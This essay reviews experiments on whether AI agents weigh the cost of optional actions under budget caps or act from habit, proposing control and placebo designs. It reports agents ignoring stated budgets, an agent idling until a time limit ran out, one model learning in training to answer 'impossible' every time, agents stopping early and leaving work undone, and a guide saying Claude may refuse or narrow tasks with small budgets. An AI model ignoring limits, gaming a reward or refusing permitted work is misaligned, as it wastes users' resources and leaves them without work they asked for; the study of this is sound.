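Under a cap, an agent acting out of habit drops whatever comes last in its routine, even if earlier steps are worth less. Suppose its routine is to search, repeat the search, open the file, correct the error, run the test, check the language version and rewrite a configuration file. With a cap of five calls, it skips only the version check and the configuration rewrite, so it looks selective. With a cap of four, it also skips the test but keeps the repeated search, whereas an agent that weighs its actions would drop the repeated search and run the test.

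A habit should also depend on cues. If the agent searches twice because the situation resembles its training, renaming the search tool or changing the layout of its results might break the routine, even though neither changes the cost or benefit of a search. Researchers can test for this break directly, which makes it better evidence of a habit than a flat curve alone.

### From a flat curve to a habit

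Suppose an agent makes as many repeated searches at a high price as at no price. To conclude that it searches out of habit, one has to assume that:

1. The agent noticed the price.
2. It believed the price was real.
3. It cared about the points it would lose.
4. It estimated that the search would gain it less than the price.
5. An agent that keeps searching under these conditions is acting out of habit.

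People often fail to notice which of their actions is hurting them. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) had 267 people play a game in which clicking on either of two planets could earn points. After a while, clicks on one planet also began to attract pirates, who stole more points than the clicks earned. Only 70 people learned to avoid that planet on their own. When the researchers told everyone which planet attracted the pirates, another 126 stopped clicking on it. Until then, those 126 had not changed their behavior in response to the losses, even though they had no habit to break. Rats that ignore punishment also seem to do so because they fail to learn which action brings it, according to *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*. An agent whose harness deducts points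 without telling it is in the same position, and in a long run it may overlook even a stated deduction.

Whether an AI agent believes the price is real is a separate question. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that people in the snack experiments knew nobody would make them eat what they earned, so the snack may never have lost its value. An agent may likewise treat a price in imaginary dollars as fictional. One check is to ask it after each run what a search cost and what its final score will be. Researchers need to match each answer to its run, because an average can look fine even if half the answers are wrong.

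An agent may also believe that extra actions will lose it points and not care. In the snack experiments, some people may have kept pressing to save food for later, to do well in the experiment or to relieve boredom. Similarly, an agent whose training rewarded only passing tests might care about passing and give no weight to points. It would still be weighing its actions, but against a goal the researcher did not intend.

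The agent might also repeat a search because it overestimates the benefit. If it thinks another search has a one in five chance of gaining 30 points, it expects to gain 6 and will search even if doing so deducts 5. That estimate could also be correct. A large enough deduction rules out both explanations. If the whole task is worth 100 points, no action can add more than 100, so a search that deducts 101 loses points on any estimate. An agent that still searches must have missed the deduction, disbelieved it, given it no weight or failed to act on what it knew.

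There is evidence for the last possibility in language models. Schmied and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. Even when it was correct, the models failed to follow it 64 percent of the time and instead chose the button with the highest reward among those they had already tried.

An agent can meet the first four conditions without having a habit. In Zeng and colleagues' game, the remaining 71 people kept clicking a considerable amount on the planet that led to losses, even after reading the explanation and passing a quiz on it. They knew how often they clicked on it, and their choices matched what they said would earn the most points. The researchers concluded that these people were acting deliberately, and found no sign that they liked rewards more or minded losses less. An agent with a standing instruction to verify everything twice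 would produce the same flat line as an agent with a habit, but because it was following the instruction.

De Wit and colleagues point out that a person may keep working for a reward that has lost its value because a habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak, and that a devaluation test cannot separate the two. To separate them in an AI agent, Schulz and Scheuber propose training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length to earn rewards, then making one reward worthless and testing both copies without feedback. If habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should persist, and it should still know which action earns which reward. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should persist and both should know less about the rewards. Where researchers can identify the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, they could also switch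 it off, which should stop persistence caused by habit but not persistence caused by weak goal-directed control.

This test requires copies of the model from different stages of training, which outside researchers usually don't have. So for most commercial agents, a flat curve can show at most that the agent did not respond to a price it had noticed, believed and cared about.

### From a falling curve to weighing

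A fall in extra actions is just as easy to misread. If a limited budget forced the fall, it is weak evidence that the agent weighs them, as the earlier example of random shoppers shows. Even if the agent could have afforded every action, it may have responded to the message about the price rather than to the price itself.

"Each search costs 5 points" also works as a hint to search less. Such cues, which the psychologist Martin Orne called demand characteristics, can lead participants to do what they think the experimenter expects. De Wit and colleagues noticed a possible example in their own work. On every day of training, they reminded people that they did not have to keep pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. In the earlier study that had found habits, people received this instruction only on the first day. De Wit and colleagues doubt that the daily reminders mattered much, but they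 accept that the reminders may have kept people focused on the goal. In a later part of the experiment, they told people outright to respond only for the snack they preferred. On average, people then pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other. This is good evidence that people can follow an instruction, but we can infer little from it about how they would have acted without one.

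Language models' training text also includes a great deal about how people respond to prices. Schulz and Scheuber examined an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted both changes and their approximate size, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing familiar text. Researchers could likewise ask other models how a person would respond to a price message. If those models predict the whole demand curve from the message alone, a smooth fall in an agent's demand as the price rises may only be an imitation of a thrifty person.

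The objection that a model may only be imitating people is weaker against claims of weighing than against claims of anxiety. If a model imitates a thrifty person so well that it drops the least valuable actions first on unfamiliar tasks, it must be tracking what those actions are worth, which is all "weighing" means here. Imitation is a serious alternative explanation only when the model cuts back on extra actions without regard to their value.

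A habit can also produce a falling curve. A model trained on tasks with high and low prices could learn to search less when the number is large and more when it is small, without comparing price with benefit. Multiplying the price and the task's value by the same factor would reveal this. An agent that weighs its actions should behave the same at a price of 5 on a task worth 100 points as at a price of 50 on a task worth 1,000. In the earlier example of five optional actions, it would take two both times. An agent that reacts only to the size of the price would take fewer actions at 50 than at 5.

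### Control conditions

Researchers can separate the effect of the price from the effect of the message by adding runs with a message of the same length that sets the price at zero. Suppose an agent makes eight searches with no message, five when told "Each search costs 0 points" and four when told "Each search costs 5 points." The mention of cost would then account for three of the four lost searches, and the price for one. However, an agent may read the zero-price message as an invitation to search freely. A third message of the same length, on a subject unrelated to cost, would help detect this.

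Tests with unrelated text also need repeated runs. The anxiety experiment used a vacuum-cleaner manual as its neutral text, and GPT-4's score fell after it read the manual. The drop did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four models. They also describe another group's experiment, in which a mindfulness exercise more than halved models' emotion ratings even though the researchers had not induced any emotion.

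Another control deducts points for an irrelevant action, much as Adams and Dickinson's control group learned to dislike the free food. In one group of runs, the agent loses 5 points per search. In another, it loses 5 points for sending an email, which the task never requires. The messages have the same length, number and thrifty tone. If the agent cuts its searches equally in both groups, it is responding to the tone. The irrelevant action must not be a substitute for searching. Deducting points for file reads, for example, could lead an agent that weighs its actions to search more.

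The researcher can also tell the agent that each search deducts 5 points from someone else's account, which does not affect the agent's score.

| Message | Agent that weighs its own score | Agent that cuts back whenever cost comes up | Agent acting out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches cost 0 points | No change | Fewer searches | No change |
| Searches cost 5 points | Drops searches worth less than 5 | Fewer searches | No change |
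| Emails cost 5 points | No change | Fewer searches | No change |
| Searches cost someone else 5 points | No change | Fewer searches | No change |

Results are hardest to interpret when someone other than the agent pays. An agent that searches less may be reacting to the word "cost", or it may care about the person paying, as developers often intend. To tell these apart, the researcher can keep the wording and amount fixed but vary the payer, for instance by charging the user in some runs and a fictional account with unlimited funds in others. An agent that saves the user's points but spends freely from the fictional account is responding to who pays.

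## Whether agents know what their actions cost

An agent can only weigh a cost it knows about. If it repeats as many searches under a tight token limit as under a loose one, this could be because it doesn't care about tokens or because it doesn't know how many it has used, and the search counts alone don't distinguish the two.

Budget awareness is an agent's ability to tell what it has spent and how much more it will need to finish. It can be separated into three abilities: reading a stated price or limit, tracking a running total, and forecasting the remaining cost. The abilities an agent needs depend on how the experiment imposes the cost.

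| What the harness does | Reading | Tracking | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts a stated price for each action, with no limit on the total | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Sets a cap and shows the balance after every action | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| States the cap once, at the start | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Suppose the agent that fixes one failing test is allowed 20 tool calls and has made 12. If the repair needs six more, the agent can spare two for optional actions. If it thinks the repair needs only three more, it will believe it can spare five. It may then take too many optional actions and run out of calls before finishing the repair, even though it weighs its actions.

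Some harnesses track the action budget for the agent. In *R³-Bench* (2026), an agent has one budget of actions for a whole set of problems, and the harness reports how many actions the agent has used and how many are left. The agent still has to forecast how many actions the remaining problems will take.

### Why the token price of a search is hard to know

A price per token is harder to use than a price per search, because the model usually rereads the whole conversation at every call and the provider charges for it each time. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, express this as a formula. Let $A$ be a stretch of work with $n_A$ calls that starts with an input of $L_A$ tokens and uses $C_A$ tokens in total. Its cost beyond rereading that starting input is $b_A = C_A - n_A L_A$. If $A$ lengthens the input by $g_A$ tokens and a second stretch $B$ follows, then for the two together

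$$b_{AB} = b_A + b_B + n_B\, g_A.$$

The last term is the cost of including the results of $A$ in every call in $B$. If a repeated search adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and 30 calls remain, the model will process 60,000 extra input tokens. With one call remaining, it will process only 2,000. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the added cost. Even so, an agent can't work out how many tokens a search will use without forecasting how many calls remain.

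### Tracking time already spent

A language model works from text, so it can infer how much time has passed only if the text contains some clue. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that models have learned how long tasks take people and can get the current time from a harness, but have no access to their own speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a model with access to its speed could estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it had written. The token count gives no clue to how long the model waits for the next message, because it writes nothing during that time.

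In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o estimated that replies had taken 42 seconds when they had taken 8. After longer tasks with tools, it estimated "30 seconds" for runs that had taken ten minutes.

Newer models estimate elapsed time much better when they have clues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 how long their finished runs had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07 when it could see the session's clues. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the transcripts, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and reached about 2.6 for the other two. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra, and without them the factor was between 1.4 and 2.0 for all three models. The agents seem to work out the time from clues such as file dates and the reported duration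 of test runs. In a harness that shows none of these, an agent would have little chance of noticing an unannounced time limit.

An agent that has a clock and understands its time limit can still overrun if it doesn't check the clock. In one run, the researchers asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It first checked the clock after about ten minutes of thinking, wrote that it wanted to pace itself to the 1.25 minutes requested, and answered about five minutes later.

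An agent also needs to know how much time has passed to judge whether a second search is redundant. An hour-old share price needs looking up again, unlike the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, with varying delays before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly. Without timestamps, the models agreed with these judgements about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, no model scored above 65 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Some repeated searches may therefore come from misjudging whether the first result is out of date, rather than from a habit of searching again.

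### Forecasting what remains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested forecasting by recording an agent doing a task without a budget constraint, then replaying the record to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, they asked the model whether the agent could still finish within a given budget. The model had to answer with a range for the remaining cost or with the word "impossible".

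The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.
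- Warehouse, a simulated supply chain with limits on money, time and storage space.

A range scored zero if it did not contain the true remaining cost. Otherwise, narrower ranges scored higher. If the true remaining cost was 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scored 0.8 and a range of 600 to 1,400 scored 0.2.

Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating costs, with a correlation of about 0.35. This figure is approximate because Lin and colleagues give it both for the accuracy of the ranges and for the judgement of whether the agent could finish. Warehouse has no success rate, so the comparison uses only the other three environments. On Search-R1, Opus completed the most tasks, 75.8 percent, but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet, which completed 71.1 percent of tasks. The highest rate at which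 any model's ranges contained the true cost, in any environment, was 50.2 percent.

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that went on to fail, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

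An optimistic agent that weighs its actions would take extra actions freely early in a run and cut back late. A researcher who counts only the total could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the cap, so it helps to count extra actions separately for the early and late parts of each run.

The models revised their estimates as runs went on, but the revisions didn't always help. On Sokoban, Gemini's judgments of whether it could finish were much more accurate over the whole run than on the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench were less accurate. The researchers also compared the Warehouse estimates with a projection that assumes an agent will keep using resources at its average rate so far. For example, an agent that has spent $40,000 in four of ten turns would be projected to spend another $60,000. The models' estimates were usually more accurate than this projection for storage space,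 but not consistently for money.

Even these imperfect forecasts could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Much of the saving came from Warehouse, where the researchers had set the targets and budgets so that half of the runs would fail. On SWE-bench, which is closer to ordinary coding work, the saving ranged from 7 to 51 percent, and no successful run would have been stopped. Search-R1 runs were so short that three of the five models would have saved nothing.

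Training improved some of these judgements more than others. Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on correct answers for Sokoban raised its accuracy at telling possible from impossible runs from 25.5 to about 90 percent. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5 to 47 percent, but only after a further round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed, and in some training runs the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. The same two-stage training brought the share to 57 percent on Search-R1 and 78.5 percent for money in Warehouse, but produced no usable ranges on SWE-bench. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward on another, so they had mostly learned the costs of the task they were trained on.

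*BAGEN* tests forecasting almost in isolation. The prompts listed how much the agent had used so far, so it didn't have to keep track. The models estimated costs in replay and didn't choose actions under a budget. The researchers calculated the early stops, and no agent decided to save anything. Forecasting well might not keep an agent from repeating searches, and an agent might drop its least valuable actions when each one has a stated price even if it forecasts badly.

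### Forecasting a whole task

Coding agents also tend to underestimate their token use before they start a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on eight models to inspect each of 500 software problems and predict how many tokens they would use to fix it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39. All eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, which accumulate as the model rereads the conversation.

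Some of this error is unavoidable. When the same agent tried the same problem four times, its longest run used about twice as many tokens as its shortest. In the runs that used more tokens, the agent also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often, so to predict its token use it would have to predict its own redundant actions.

Predicting a task's cost also uses tokens. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many on the prediction as on the task. An agent under a tight cap may therefore have good reason not to estimate its remaining costs carefully.

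Ouyang and colleagues compared agents' forecasts of their token use with those of a small statistical program. On software problems, GPT-5.4's initial forecasts were off by an average of 152,000 tokens, and the program's by 144,000. During a run, GPT-5.4's forecasts of the remaining token use were off by 126,000 tokens, and the program's by 80,000. The program had an advantage because it had learned from recorded runs of similar tasks, which the agent had not seen. The researchers also asked the agents for ranges that should contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 53 percent of the time at the start of a task and 77 percent of the time during it.

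Agents tend to overestimate how much time they will need, whereas they tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then measured how long the agents took with no time limit. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and 63 to 83 percent of them were too high. An agent with both biases would take too many extra actions under a token cap and too few under a time limit, even if it cared equally about tokens and time. The token and time studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown both biases in the same agent.

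An agent can follow a time limit without making a good forecast. When the researchers asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 percent of that time in 63 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for Fable. Astra did not always have enough useful work to fill the time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which it had used tools and finished on time. In 24, it ended by rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. The rechecking is poor evidence that Astra habitually checks its work, since the user had asked it to keep working.

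### Separating ignorance from indifference

To test whether a curve is flat because the agent doesn't know its costs, a researcher can give it that information. The agent would see only its cap in one group of runs, its cap and running balance in a second, and both of those plus a forecast of what finishing will take in a third. A program like the one Ouyang and colleagues built could supply the forecast, since it needs only about 33 milliseconds of computing per run. If extra actions decrease only in the third group, the agent probably lacked a forecast. If they stay level in all three, ignorance of the cost is a less likely explanation.

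The forecast might also act as a hint to economise. Researchers can check for this by varying the cap so that the forecast cost is sometimes far below it and sometimes close to it. An agent that uses the forecast should cut back only when the forecast cost is close to the cap.

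## Limits on steps, tool calls, tokens and time

A cap can reduce an agent's extra actions in two ways. It can end the run before the agent takes them, whether or not the agent knows about the cap. An agent that knows about the cap may also choose to skip some of them. Only that choice is evidence that the agent weighs its actions. Researchers can isolate it by comparing a disclosed cap with an undisclosed cap of the same size.

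### What a silent cap does

*SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on three-dimensional scenes, isolates the mechanical effect of a step cap. The researchers scored finished runs as they stood at selected steps, as if each run had stopped there, so the agents could not have reacted to the caps. Overall scores were 12.0 to 27.7 points higher with a cap of 150 steps than with a cap of 10, depending on the agent. The average gain was 51.3 points on camera tasks, but in another category scores changed by only −3.0 to +6.1 points.

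Silent token caps affect some models much more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied token limits, some of them simulated, to six reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Without a fixed limit, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Accuracy fell substantially as the limits tightened, and models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy. A silent cap of 8,000 tokens would cut off an average-length Qwen response less than halfway through and leave an average-length Gemini response intact. The cap would therefore reduce Qwen's token use much more than Gemini's, although neither model had chosen to write less.

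When a silent cap limits an agent's searches, the average number of searches can rise with the cap and then level off, even if the agent ignores the cap. Suppose three runs would make 4, 12 and 26 searches without a cap, an average of 14. A silent cap of 10 changes these to 4, 10 and 10, an average of 8. A cap of 30 or 100 leaves the average at 14.

### Budget Tracker and the 40 percent saving

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly this pattern in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They tested an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from BrowseComp, which require persistent web research. The agent could search for a list of results with short extracts, or open a page and read it. Each tool had its own cap, and the run stopped when the agent answered or reached either cap.

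In some runs, the researchers used Budget Tracker, which adds text after each tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain.

| Cap on each tool | Budget shown to the agent | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
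| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues report that Budget Tracker uses 40.4 percent fewer searches and costs 31.3 percent less, but both figures compare a disclosed cap of 10 with an undisclosed cap of 100. An undisclosed cap of 10 reduces searches more, by 45 percent, so the saving comes from the smaller cap. With the cap at 10 in both cases, disclosure raised searches by 8 percent, pages opened by 82 percent and cost by 31 percent.

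The comparison supports the researchers' main point about accuracy relative to cost. With its budget shown, the agent answered about as many questions correctly as it did with ten times the cap, at a lower cost. But these results give no reason to think that showing an agent its budget makes it do less.

Liu and colleagues also note that the agent searched about as often under a cap of 30 as under a cap of 100, and take this as a sign of a rigid strategy. However, only 9 percent of questions reached the cap of 30 and none reached 100. Raising the cap from 30 to 100 makes almost no difference to an agent that would stop after about 14 searches anyway, so an agent that weighs its actions would also search about as often under both caps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which searched about twice as often, reached the cap of 30 on 43 percent of questions. Its average rose from 22.77 searches at that cap to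 29.93 at a cap of 100.

### A displayed budget as permission to spend

An agent can read "10 searches remaining" as a warning to search sparingly or as permission to use all 10. In this experiment, unused searches had no value, so an agent that weighed its actions had good reason to run any search that might help. If it didn't know the cap, it might have stopped early in case extra searches counted against it. Once it knew the cap, it could safely use more.

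Budget Tracker's instructions also encouraged spending. While at least 70 percent of the budget remained, they recommended three to five different searches at once and up to two or three pages. As the budget ran down, they recommended fewer and more precise searches, and below 10 percent, at most one more call. An agent can stay above the 70 percent threshold or at it for only three searches with a cap of 10, but for 30 with a cap of 100. It could therefore search more broadly under a larger cap just by following the instructions, without working out what any search was worth. Researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the balance by showing the balance alone.

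Two further experiments in the same study give better evidence that disclosure changes what agents do. In the first, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with a single cap on all its tool calls. When the agent wasn't told the cap, it made 6.29 calls per task at a cap of 10 and 6.59 at a cap of 50. With Budget Tracker, it made 5.38 and 6.82, respectively. Disclosure therefore reduced calls by 14 percent at a cap of 10, and the cap can't explain this because it was the same in both groups. The average success rate also rose from 47.8 to 55.5 percent. With 50 calls available, the agent used about seven, so it did not treat the budget as an amount it had to use up.

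The second experiment tested an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With a cap of 50 calls, the agent made 46.0 calls per problem without Budget Tracker and 45.7 with it, but the share of problems it solved rose from 36.8 to 55.4 percent. The agent may have become more selective, replacing less useful calls with better ones. Or it may have made much the same calls but submitted its repair before the cap stopped it. The results fit both explanations because Liu and colleagues did not measure how useful each call was.

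The researchers also built a harness called BATS, short for Budget Aware Test-time Scaling, designed to use the whole budget. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that could produce candidate answers and those that could check them, then keeps a checklist of what it has tried and what each step used. When it proposes an answer, a verification step checks it against every clue. Depending on the result and the budget left, the agent accepts the answer, continues or tries a different approach. After accepting an answer, the harness starts a new attempt with the remaining budget, and at the end a model picks the best answer.

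With each tool capped at 100 calls, BATS made 87.3 searches per BrowseComp question and answered 24.6 percent correctly, for about $1.10. The ordinary agent made 14.24 searches and answered 12.6 percent correctly, for about 10 cents. Stopping BATS at its first accepted answer lowered accuracy to 18.7 percent. Much of the work it did after that answer was therefore useful. The large number of searches is weak evidence of the model's own inclination to search, because the harness kept restarting it.

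### Token budgets in prompts

Experiments with stated token budgets began with models that answered in a single reply and had no tools. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours in a week of after-work activities. The model used 258 tokens when told only to think step by step, 86 when also told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when the limit was lowered to fewer than 10. It gave the right answer all three times.

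Han and colleagues started from the length of a model's normal answer and repeatedly halved the stated budget while the answer stayed correct. Token use fell at first, then rose again once the budget became unreasonably small. They called this rebound "token elasticity", although it differs from elasticity in economics. They think a model that cannot meet the limit goes back to longer reasoning. Nothing stopped or penalised a reply that exceeded the budget, so even a model that weighed its tokens had no reason to keep trying to meet it.

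A dose-response curve can therefore change direction. Compared with no budget, a budget of 10 tokens would give a fall of 39 percent, and a budget of 50 would give a fall of 67 percent. Testing only the harshest limit would understate how much reasoning the model could leave out.

Han and colleagues then had the model estimate a suitable budget for each question and put that number in the prompt. This reduced token use by 67 percent on average, and accuracy fell by less than 3 percent. They suspect that much of the removed text came from training in which human raters preferred detailed answers. If so, the model had learned a habit of writing at length that a single sentence in the prompt could largely override.

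Later methods are designed to avoid the rebound or to teach models to set their own limits. *From Long to Lean* (2025) shortens a model's reasoning over several rounds instead of imposing a tight budget at once. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to output a token budget before answering and then stay within it. All three methods shorten a model's written reasoning, but an agent that writes less before each search may still make as many searches.

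### A budget message tested against a placebo

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applied the placebo idea to a coding agent. In the main experiment, the main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had to repair 136 small Python programs and worked on each one four times under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The placebo was a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

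| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Tokens per run | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget | No | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 630 | 53.5% |
| Placebo | Yes | 602 | 60.7% |
| Budget | Yes | 609 | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap without announcing it reduced token use by 94 percent. Announcing it reduced use by another 3 percent, but the placebo sentence reduced it by 4 percent. Without the placebo, the researchers would have credited the budget message with raising the repair rate by 4.4 percentage points. Compared with the placebo, it lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A countdown after every attempt did no better than an unrelated line of text, with repair rates of 58.0 and 58.7 percent respectively.

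When the researchers stated a token budget but did not enforce it, the model used six times the budget, though still 8 percent fewer tokens than with no message. Most of the tokens in both groups came from runs that got stuck and reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. There were 121 of these runs with the message and 136 without it, so the small reduction may reflect 15 fewer stuck runs. This test also had no placebo group, so the difference may have nothing to do with the budget.

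This is good evidence that the budget message did not make the model more economical, but it is a poor test of whether the model weighs optional actions. The model had to submit a complete program on every turn, and the harness returned only the number of tests passed. The model had no searches or checks to drop, so it could save tokens only by writing shorter replies. Nabi and colleagues also note that an agent can count its remaining rounds exactly, but not its remaining tokens. Disclosing the budget might help more when the cap is on rounds or tool calls.

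### Ramp's experiments with a live counter

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) tested token budgets on an agent that could choose its own actions. The agent used GPT-5.4 and had a budget of 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified problem. The study concludes that agents need spending controls from outside, and Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software that companies use to control their spending.

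The researchers added a live counter to the prompt, with a warning that going over the budget would end the run and fail the task. They then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens. Neither change had a measurable effect on the agent's success rate, average spending or number of turns. Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. When the researchers added a tool for requesting more tokens, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

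An agent that weighed its token use had reason to respond to both the warning and the efficiency score. The lack of response therefore suggests that the agent didn't weigh its token use, provided it noticed and believed the messages. The unused request tool is weaker evidence, because an agent that didn't expect to run out had no reason to use it, and Lin and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate how much they will need to finish. Ramp gives no spending figures for these tests, so it is hard to tell how large an effect the tests could have missed.

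These results differ sharply from those of Liu and colleagues, although both teams used the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, and problems from the same set. Liu and colleagues showed a different model its remaining tool calls, with advice on how to use them, and it solved many more problems. Ramp showed GPT-5.4 its remaining tokens. The models, the resource and the advice all differed, so nobody can yet say which mattered. A useful next experiment would test one model with a call counter and with a token counter, each with and without the advice.

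Ramp next made the agent decide what to do when it reached its limit. The agent approved more spending 97 percent of the time when the prompt presented this as the default, and 79 percent of the time when the prompt presented approval and denial neutrally. The high approval rates do not show that the agent failed to weigh the cost, because approval carried no stated charge and denial meant leaving the task unfinished. The 18-point difference is stronger evidence of that failure. The wording did not change what either option was worth, so an agent comparing their value should have chosen the same way under both prompts.

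The researchers then gave the decision to a separate model, which they called a controller. It saw the task, the number of tokens used and a record of the files changed, tests run and commands executed. Approval earned 1 point if the run later succeeded and nothing if it failed, while denial always earned half a point. If $p$ is the chance of success, the controller should approve when

$$p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

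Six models decided whether to approve more tokens on 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more. They were right 49 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ramp says four of the six approved in almost every case, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved only 53 to 59 percent of the runs.

Telling the controllers that about half of such runs succeed helped little, and their accuracy ranged from 52 to 62 percent. When the researchers told them the chance of success for each task, all six were right every time. The models could therefore apply the rule but struggled to estimate $p$ from the record of the work. The test was easy, since Ramp describes the task-specific odds as perfect foresight. It also had models judge another agent's spending, and the working agent never had those odds.

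### Hurrying near a perceived limit

Some models react to a limit by stopping too soon. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and a long run can fill it. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes models that begin to wrap up early as they approach what they treat as the end of this window. Engineers call this "context anxiety", and it was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests. Summarising the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue was not enough to fix it, so the engineers had to start a new agent with an empty context and written notes on the remaining work.

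Wrapping up early reduces extra actions, but it can also leave necessary work undone. An agent that weighed its actions would drop repeated searches first and keep working on unfinished features. Anthropic does not say which actions Sonnet 4.5 dropped, so its account shows that the model responds to a perceived limit but gives no evidence that it drops the less useful actions first.

The behaviour also changed quickly between models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it had disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5 with the same harness, so starting new agents was no longer useful. A finding about how one model responds to a limit may not hold for its successor.

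### Countdowns that developers show to models

Developers now offer budget displays as a product feature. Anthropic's programming guide *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that some Claude models see as they work. According to the guide, Claude uses the countdown to set priorities and finish cleanly. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing.

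According to the guide, Claude may refuse a task, greatly narrow it or stop early with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini instead wrote more when the budget became impossible to meet. An agent that refuses a task makes no repeated searches, but a researcher should not count that as a reduction in surplus actions.

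The countdown also differs from the user's bill. It subtracts each tool result only once, when Claude first sees it, and not when Claude rereads it on later calls. In the earlier example of a repeated search with 30 calls still to come, the countdown would include only a thirtieth of the extra input tokens. An agent that used this countdown to weigh its actions would underestimate how much skipping an early search saves.

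Researchers could use the countdown to separate the effect of the token balance an agent sees from the effect of the limit the harness enforces. A programmer can set the displayed balance by hand, and the guide warns that setting it too low makes Claude finish earlier than it needs to. A researcher could therefore copy one unfinished run, show 80,000 remaining tokens in some copies and 30,000 in others, and let each copy continue until the agent stops. Any difference in optional actions would come from the displayed balance, because the harness would not cut any run short. The guide does not report such an experiment.

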